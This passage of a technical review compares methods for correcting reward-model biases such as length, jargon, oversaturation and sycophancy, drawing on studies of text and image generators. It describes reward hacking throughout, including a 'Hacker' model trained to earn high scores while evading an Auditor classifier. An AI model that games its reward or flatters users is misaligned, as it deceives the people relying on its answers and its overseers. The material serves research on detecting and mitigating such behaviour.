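After measuring the reward models' biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct them with new training pairs. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, such as jargon. A language model rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and they trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen answer. They mixed in ordinary examples so that the new pairs would not distort the training data too much.

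On average, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

The design of the pairs helps to explain these increases, because the added feature appears only in the losing answer. The reward model therefore learns that the feature is bad, not that it is irrelevant. This is useful for jargon, which the reward models scored too highly, but harmful for lists, which they scored about as highly as people did. Adding the feature to both answers in some pairs might teach a reward model to ignore it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of pair but first generates explanations of a reward model's choices, which could reveal biases nobody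 had thought to look for.

Such pairs should be easier to make with pictures, because a program can raise the saturation and leave every object in place, while a language model that adds jargon to a text may also change its meaning. Mannering and colleagues made 16,000 edited faces, varying 40 attributes one at a time. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. They used the faces to test these models but not to retrain them. Azuma and Matsui's defence against typographic attacks did train on altered pictures, but it was meant to improve CLIP's classifications.

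Retraining a preference judge on oversaturated copies therefore looks practical but untested. The experimenter would first need to know where extra colour stops helping, to avoid the problem with lists. The stepwise saturation test proposed earlier would show this.

### Removing a direction inside the judge

Before it computes a score, a reward model represents each answer as a vector, a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction among these vectors that corresponds to length. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477 words. They subtracted the average vector of the short solutions from that of the long ones and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p. For any new answer with vector h, they removed the part that lies along p:

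corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If the vectors have only two numbers each and p is (1, 0), then h = (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The reward model then computes its score from the corrected vector.

In an older reward model that favoured long answers, the correction reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on a different benchmark. Some newer reward models favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones, and the correction reduced that bias too. Average accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

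The method also reduced the penalty for hedging, but it failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. Saturation may pose a similar problem, because vivid colour suits only some prompts.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, have tested a related method while training an image generator. HPSv2.1 compares a vector for the picture with a vector for the prompt. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learned a vector v that shifts the prompt's vector e. Apart from some rescaling, the shifted vector is

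e + (2ω − 1) × v

where ω, a number greater than 1, sets the strength. They then trained the generator on the corrected score, and report greater variety and better human preference than with earlier methods.

This repair differs slightly from the one for text. Fein and colleagues find a direction from a controlled contrast between long and short answers, then remove it from the answer's vector. Chen and colleagues learn v by maximising the corrected scores of pictures from the untuned generator. As a result, v may capture what those pictures have in common, and part of the benefit could come from keeping the trained generator close to its original style. A closer copy of the text method, which also seems untested, would compare ordinary pictures with oversaturated copies and remove the resulting direction from the picture's vector.

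### When a repair moves the problem

A repair can reduce the bias it targets and make another one worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score. The strongest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens, and they ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No charge | Strongest charge |
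|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the training a success. Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

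The covariance rule from the previous section suggests how. At the start of training, a feature f now changes at the rate

covariance of f with the judge's score − λ × covariance of f with length

Confident answers can be shorter because they leave out hedges. The second covariance, between confidence and length, is then negative, so subtracting it raises confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to penalise.

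The same reasoning predicts more sycophancy. Among 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had been at fault in a quarrel, those that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. But the GRPO runs showed no significant change in sycophancy, so a correlation like this is only a rough guide to which behaviors training will strengthen.

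Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave the model less room to work towards the right one. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of overconfidence, and it used only one language model and one reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of a repair by its effect on true quality and on unwanted features other than the target:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
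|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO result counts as harmful substitution in this classification. The last column includes changes in either direction, so a length penalty that also reduced flattery would count as a contaminated success, although most developers would welcome that result. Another category covers repairs whose outcome depends on which test data the developer used to estimate the correction.

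### Why a fixed test set can't distinguish these outcomes

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose two developers use the same reward model and the same test answers, and both subtract one point per unit of length. In the first developer's reference model, length and confidence are unrelated. In the second's, shorter answers tend to be more confident, and the covariance between length and confidence is −0.5. If the features follow bell curves, the score is linear and β is 1, the correction leaves average confidence unchanged in the first trained model but raises it by 0.5 in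 the second. Both developers get the same test results because neither reference model wrote the test answers.

The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Under a second theorem, developers can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the other features in outputs from models trained with and without the correction. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and the method works only for features on the developer's list.

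Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two different reference models, using best-of-n or a short training run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should also report how the correction changes the size of the scores, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. Otherwise, a correction could seem to work only because it weakened the training.

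Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to establish success in this sense. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran themselves. One of those two, Fein and colleagues' method, still improved quality with four of the five reward models. Of the other 25 works, 12 reported better quality on the outputs of a trained or selected model but did not track enough other features, and 13 did not measure quality on such outputs.

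### Measuring more than saturation

No image study seems to have tested whether suppressing saturation moves the problem to other features, so the risk for pictures is an inference from text. A simple calculation shows one way it could happen. Suppose a judge rewards saturation and contrast equally, and the two vary independently along bell curves of the same width. Removing the reward for saturation leaves the increase in contrast unchanged at the same β. But if the developer then trains until the KL divergence is as large as before, the increase in contrast is 41% larger, because contrast now accounts for all of the divergence.

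In real pictures, high saturation may tend to go with high contrast, in which case a penalty on saturation would reduce both. The greater danger would be features that become more common as saturation falls. For example, if muted pictures often have blurred backgrounds, the penalty would push the generator towards blur.

Image judges reward several features that generators could exploit instead of colour. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports that HPSv2 tends to favour bright light, detailed compositions and vivid colour, while PickScore favours dim light, simple compositions and muted colour. The study trained models that fill in missing parts of pictures. With HPSv2 as the judge, BrushNet's already vibrant pictures became too bright and unnaturally vivid, while the plainer FLUX.1 Fill produced pleasing results. The effect of a judge therefore depends on the generator, as it does on the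 reference model in the theorem.

Ban and colleagues' results may include a case of substitution. Their first trained version of FLUX.2-dev added garbled lettering and turned requested illustrations into photographs, so they trained a second version that earned no preference reward for pictures with these faults. The two versions beat the untuned model about equally often (64.2% and 63.5%). The first clearly lost to it on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the second on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups, so the second clearly lost on 142 prompts where the first did not. But two runs of the same recipe would also lose on different prompts, and the paper reports only one run of each version and does not describe the result as substitution.

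To test for substitution directly, an experimenter could train one copy of a generator on the ordinary judge and another on a judge corrected for saturation. Both copies would then make new pictures from the same prompts and starting noise. Besides saturation, the experimenter should measure:

- contrast, as the spread of brightness within each picture;
- blur, as the loss of fine detail, especially in backgrounds;
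- composition, including how similar the layouts are across different starting noise;
- artefacts, such as extra limbs and warped objects.

People should count the artefacts, because Hong and colleagues found that the usual image judges all tend to miss them. People's choices between the two copies' pictures would measure true quality. If they preferred the less saturated pictures but the backgrounds had become blurrier, the repair would be a contaminated success. Repeating the test with a second generator whose untuned pictures are plainer or more vivid would show how much the result depends on the starting model.

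## Which repairs for images could help language models?

Most repairs for text start from a named fault, such as excess length or jargon, so they can't correct a bias that nobody has noticed. Several repairs for images don't require anyone to identify the fault, because they rely on indirect signs that the judge is wrong, such as a low score from a different judge or a growing difference between the generator's pictures and good ones. Language models could use most of these repairs with little change. Sycophancy is the hardest fault to correct this way, because people may prefer sycophantic answers and other judges may share that preference.

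### Penalising only the doubtful outputs

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the most doubtful scores, so that it doesn't slow learning from the rest. To find them, it compares the judge used in training with two auxiliary judges, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

doubt = win rate with the training judge − average win rate with the auxiliary judges

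Suppose a picture of a shopfront outscores 95% of the batch on OCR, but only 20% and 30% of it on the two auxiliary judges. Its doubt is the OCR figure minus the average of the other two, or 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The KL penalty applies only to the pictures with the highest doubt, about 10% of the total.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a set limit, or after a set number of steps. A third part of the method favours varied pictures. The table shows He and colleagues' results from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on the reward from GenEval's object detector.

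| Version | GenEval | HPSv3 (held-out judge) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Small penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the part for variety | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as well as training without a penalty did and lost much less on other measures. It still did some damage, since the HPSv3 score ended below the untuned model's. With OCR as the reward, the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400. Repeated resets of the reference model could explain this decline, because they let the reward's effect accumulate, but longer training alone could also explain it.

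He and colleagues also list the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among their unseen tests. But their method uses both to choose which pictures to penalise, so HPSv3 is a fairer test.

The lighter penalty also helped the generator learn to draw a number of objects that was not in its training prompts. After training with GARDO on prompts for one to nine objects, the generator drew exactly ten in 38% of attempts, compared with 28% when trained without any penalty and 9% with a penalty of the same strength on every picture. The untuned model did so in 1% of attempts.

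Combining judges is an older idea in text. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested an ensemble that averages the scores of several independently trained reward models. It reduced sycophancy in the language model Llama-3.1-8B from 67.6% to 49.8%. Helpfulness also fell, from 79.2 to 66.9, so part of the improvement may have come from weaker training overall. Penalising only the answers the judges disagree on, as GARDO would, seems to have been only proposed for text so far.

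GARDO's check for disagreement between judges would probably miss most sycophancy. If a flattering answer outscores 95% of the batch on the training judge, and 90% and 92% on two reward models trained on similar votes, the gap between the first figure and the average of the other two is only 0.04. The same problem occurs with images when the training judge is a preference model. After HPSv2 training oversaturated FLUX.1-dev's pictures, both of GARDO's auxiliary judges scored them slightly higher than before, so disagreement between the judges would have given little warning.

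Even when an answer is flagged, the penalty for moving away from the reference model might be too small. In the earlier example, a model that went from agreeing with mistaken users 30% of the time to always agreeing had a penalty of about 0.05 points at β = 0.04. If the reference model is reset when agreement has reached 60%, the penalty for the remaining increase falls to 0.02. A text version should therefore lower the reward for a disputed answer directly. It would also need an auxiliary judge without the bias, such as a program that checks facts or a reward model trained on the views of people not involved in the dispute.

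### Rewarding variety

The part of GARDO that encourages variety works within each group of pictures that GRPO compares. A vision network, DINOv3, turns each picture into a vector, and GARDO measures the distance from each picture to its nearest neighbour in the group. It multiplies the picture's advantage by that distance only if the advantage is positive, so poor pictures get no extra credit for being unusual. If two pictures each have an advantage of +1 and their distances are 0.05 and 0.30, their advantages become +0.05 and +0.30, and the more unusual picture counts six times as much.

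This part raised the variety score from 20.0 to 25.0 in GenEval training, above the untuned model's 21.8. The variety score also uses distances between such vectors, so human viewers should check whether the pictures look more varied. Liu and colleagues' DRIFT, another image method, also builds an incentive for variety into training.

A diversity bonus for text has to measure differences in meaning. The wording of Olmo 3 Think's stories became more varied while their meaning became less varied. A bonus for varied wording would have rewarded that change.

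More variety wouldn't necessarily reduce sycophancy either. Suppose seven of eight answers agree with a mistaken user and score 0.6, while the eighth corrects the mistake and scores 0.5. This eighth answer is the most unusual in the group, but its advantage is −2.65. GARDO's rule multiplies only positive advantages, so training still discourages the correct answer.

A reward can also apply to a whole batch of answers. Suppose an editor wants four story ideas, and the reward is their average quality plus 0.2 times the average distance between them. Four copies of an idea with quality 0.90 would score 0.90, while four different ideas with an average quality of 0.85 and an average distance of 0.5 would score 0.95. Training has to divide this reward among the answers, for example by measuring how much it falls when each one is removed. That takes more computation, and a large weight on distance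 could favour odd answers over good ones.

Batch rewards are more promising for sycophancy if the batch contains different users. A developer could ask the model twice whether a claim is true, once as a user who believes it and once as a user who doubts it, and reduce the reward if the verdict changes. This doesn't require knowing the right verdict. However, a model that gave both users the same wrong answer would pass, and so would one that praised every poem. The test must also exclude cases where the user's message contains evidence that should change the answer.

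### Using ranks instead of scores

Wang and colleagues' Pref-GRPO replaces each picture's score with its win rate in direct comparisons. The generator draws eight pictures for each prompt, and a vision-language judge compares all 28 pairs. A picture that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7, and GRPO uses these rewards as usual.

On the paper's own benchmark, this raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 61.3 to 69.5. Training on UnifiedReward's scores raised it to 63.6, and converting those scores into win rates raised it to 64.3. The conversion visibly reduced the drift towards darkness but contributed only 0.7 of the 5.8-point improvement over training on ordinary scores. The other 5.1 points came with the change to a judge that compares pictures directly.

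With eight pictures per prompt, the comparisons took 7 seconds per training step, while ordinary scoring took 3. With 16 pictures, they took 22 seconds and ordinary scoring took 5. Long answers could make comparisons even slower for text, because the judge has to read two answers for each comparison.

The conversion doesn't depend on images, so anyone training a language model with GRPO could apply it to existing scores. Language-model researchers already had direct preference optimisation, but Pref-GRPO differs by comparing the generator's new outputs throughout training.

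Win rates could protect a language model from a few extreme scores, but not from a judge that consistently prefers flattery. Wang and colleagues tested their method with random errors by reversing 10% of the comparisons, and the benchmark score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. A preference for flattery wouldn't cancel out as random errors do, because the flattering answer tends to beat any honest answer it is compared with.

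A simpler alternative is to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For example, if two answers flatter the user and score 0.501, and two don't and score 0.500, ordinary GRPO gives the flattering answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Using win rates instead of scores gives the same advantages. Without the division, the advantages are +0.0005 and −0.0005. Dropping the division therefore limits the harm from a slight bias in the judge, but not from a strong one.

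He and colleagues cite earlier work that had already made this change in language models. It helped a little in their image experiments. At the end of OCR training, the HPSv3 score was 8.32 with the change and 8.11 without it, both far below the untuned model's 9.70.

### A fault detector from 200 pictures

ArtifactReward adds a judge for warped objects, extra limbs and similar faults. Hong and colleagues did not train a new network for it. They used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the question that they put to an existing vision-language model, starting from whether the picture contained artefacts that looked unrealistic. The procedure was:

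1. Ask the current question about the labelled pictures and collect the wrong answers.
2. Have a model analyse some of these mistakes and rewrite the question.
3. Keep the versions that work best, and repeat.

One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no". On the 202 pairs described earlier, ArtifactReward gave the clean picture the higher score 161 times and tied twice, an accuracy of 0.80. The next best judge, ImageReward, reached 0.68, and HPS reached 0.53.

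Adding it to HPS reversed the overall loss on the WISE benchmark for the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro:

| Training | Consistency | Realism | Beauty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

Consistency with the prompt stayed slightly below its original level, so the improvement came from the other two qualities. Hong and colleagues tested five combinations of judges on two sizes of Janus-Pro. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism and the overall grade in all ten cases but lowered the beauty grade in seven. They attribute the lower beauty grades to less exaggerated colour, which many people would count as an improvement. GPT-4o gave all these grades. ArtifactReward can still make mistakes that a generator could learn to exploit.

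Automatic prompt improvement came from research on language models, so it would be easy to apply to text again. Beigi and colleagues provide some evidence that a prompted detector can work on text. They asked GPT-4 to judge 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored highly. On a scale where 1 means genuine, GPT-4 gave the good answers an average of 0.78 and the exploits an average of 0.34.

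The harder part for sycophancy is finding reliable labels. Almost anyone can flag a third arm in a picture, but a person who has just received flattering advice may rate it as excellent. The labels should come from people with no stake in the advice, or from questions with known answers. The examples also need to include users who are right. Otherwise the improved question could detect agreement rather than sycophancy, the problem Fein and colleagues met when they tried to remove sycophancy from a reward model.

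### Judges that keep learning

A fixed judge keeps the same weaknesses throughout training. Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, instead corrects the judge during training. A stronger generator, Qwen-Image, first produces eight reference pictures for each prompt. Training then proceeds normally until pictures from the generator being trained score higher on average than the references. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrain part of the judge to score the references higher.

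With PickScore as the reward model, the method scored 22.78, almost the same as ordinary Flow-GRPO's 22.82, but people preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons. Some of PickScore's bias remained. People preferred the images' aesthetics to those of the untuned generator in 72.6% of comparisons, but image quality still tended to suffer.

Results were more even when Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with a small classifier built on DINO, a vision network that has no preference training. The classifier only had to distinguish reference pictures from generated ones. The human raters judged this version better than the untuned generator in aesthetics, quality and match with the prompt. Using 200 reference pictures worked about as well as using 1,000, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

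Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, retrain the judge (the discriminator) throughout training instead of waiting for a warning sign. They collected 13,000 pictures from a Google generator, one per prompt, and trained the judge to tell them from FLUX.1-dev's pictures. FLUX.1-dev in turn learned to make pictures that the judge couldn't tell from Google's.

The mathematics explains why this can stop an exploit from spreading. If the judge weighs the two sources equally and learns perfectly, the score it gives to any kind of output is

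share among references / (share among references + share among generated outputs)

Suppose 10% of the reference pictures have very vivid colour, but the share in the generator's output has drifted to 40%. Vivid pictures then score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and the rest score 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Training therefore reduces the generator's share of vivid pictures until it is back at 10%, where both kinds score 0.5. A fixed judge that gives vivid pictures higher scores would keep pushing the share up.

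An experiment by Ma and colleagues supports the idea. When they trained a reward model on the same data and then froze it, FLUX.1-dev's benchmark score rose from 51.8 to 59.8 in 50 steps but fell to 58.0 by step 400. With the discriminator, the score reached 62.2 at step 400 and 63.4 at step 800.

Adding the discriminator to training on HPSv3 raised the benchmark score from 58.5 to 60.9 and the HPSv3 score from 12.2 to 12.9. Ma and colleagues describe the run on HPSv3 alone as reward hacking, but its benchmark score was well above the untuned model's, so by that measure it would not meet the stricter definition used earlier.

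The main technical obstacle for text is stability. The more stable version of FAIL sends the discriminator's gradient through the picture, which doesn't work with separate tokens. The version that uses only scores can handle tokens. It raised the benchmark score of X-Omni, an image generator that produces pictures token by token, from 28.3 to 54.2, compared with 41.4 from only imitating the examples. But on FLUX.1-dev, training with this version collapsed after about 450 steps.

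Neither method would remove sycophancy that is already in the references. By the same formula, if the reference answers agree with mistaken users 30% of the time, training moves the model towards 30%. This would prevent a rise to 60% but would also raise the rate of a model that started at 10%. Ma and colleagues warn that the generator will copy any bias in its examples. Mao and colleagues used this effect to give their generator an anime style, by choosing anime references.

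Another chatbot's answers would therefore be a poor choice of reference unless someone had checked them for sycophancy, even though both image methods used another generator's pictures. Carefully checked answers would cost more to collect, but the result with 200 reference pictures suggests that a small set might be enough to start with.

### A Hacker and an Auditor

Adversarial Reward Auditing already applies a similar contest to language models. Beigi and colleagues train two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker, a language model, learns to earn high scores without being detected. The Auditor, a small classifier, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. Its input is the reward model's internal vector for each answer, which contains more information than the final score.

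Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so the method has to choose which ones to use as bad examples. It compares each one with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. The suspicion is then 1.8 if C is 0.1 and 0.2 if C is 0.9.

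In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues train a new model on the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine. For sycophancy the best power was 2. The Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploits, which gives multipliers of 0.79 and 0.04. (The scores have to be positive for this to work, since multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it.)

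The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy test checks whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| Reward model retrained on answers that divide an ensemble | 47.6% | 72.8 |
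| Reward model retrained once on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The Auditor removed nearly all the added sycophancy and almost none of the added helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues argue that disagreement within an ensemble is a weak signal here because the reward models learned the same biases from the same data. Retraining on the Hacker's answers provides much of the benefit by itself, and checking every answer during training adds more.

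The Auditor also helped with exploits it hadn't trained on. An Auditor trained only on long answers reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. One trained on cheating in programming tasks reduced it only to 54.8%, so the transfer depends on how similar the exploits are.

Unlike the judges in the image methods, the Auditor stops learning before the final model's training begins. Beigi and colleagues expect this to be safe because the Hacker tried to deceive the Auditor and the final model doesn't. Exploits that the Hacker missed might still emerge in a much longer training run. The method also needs access to the reward model's internals and two rounds of reinforcement learning, and it sometimes punishes good answers. For sycophancy, the Auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of good answers and missed 8.6% of the exploits.

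These results are the best evidence here that an adversarial repair can reduce sycophancy, but the test used questions with correct answers. Beigi and colleagues also checked the Auditor's good examples against known results for each task, which can't be done for advice about a quarrel. This check gave the Auditor information that raters' preferences alone might not contain.

If people preferred the flattering advice, the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one would point towards flattery. A flattering answer from the Hacker would then have a high C and arouse little suspicion. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other repairs. Removing C from the formula barely changed their result (38.1% sycophancy), but removing it wouldn't help with the quarrel, because the preferred answers would still train the Auditor to treat flattery as genuine.
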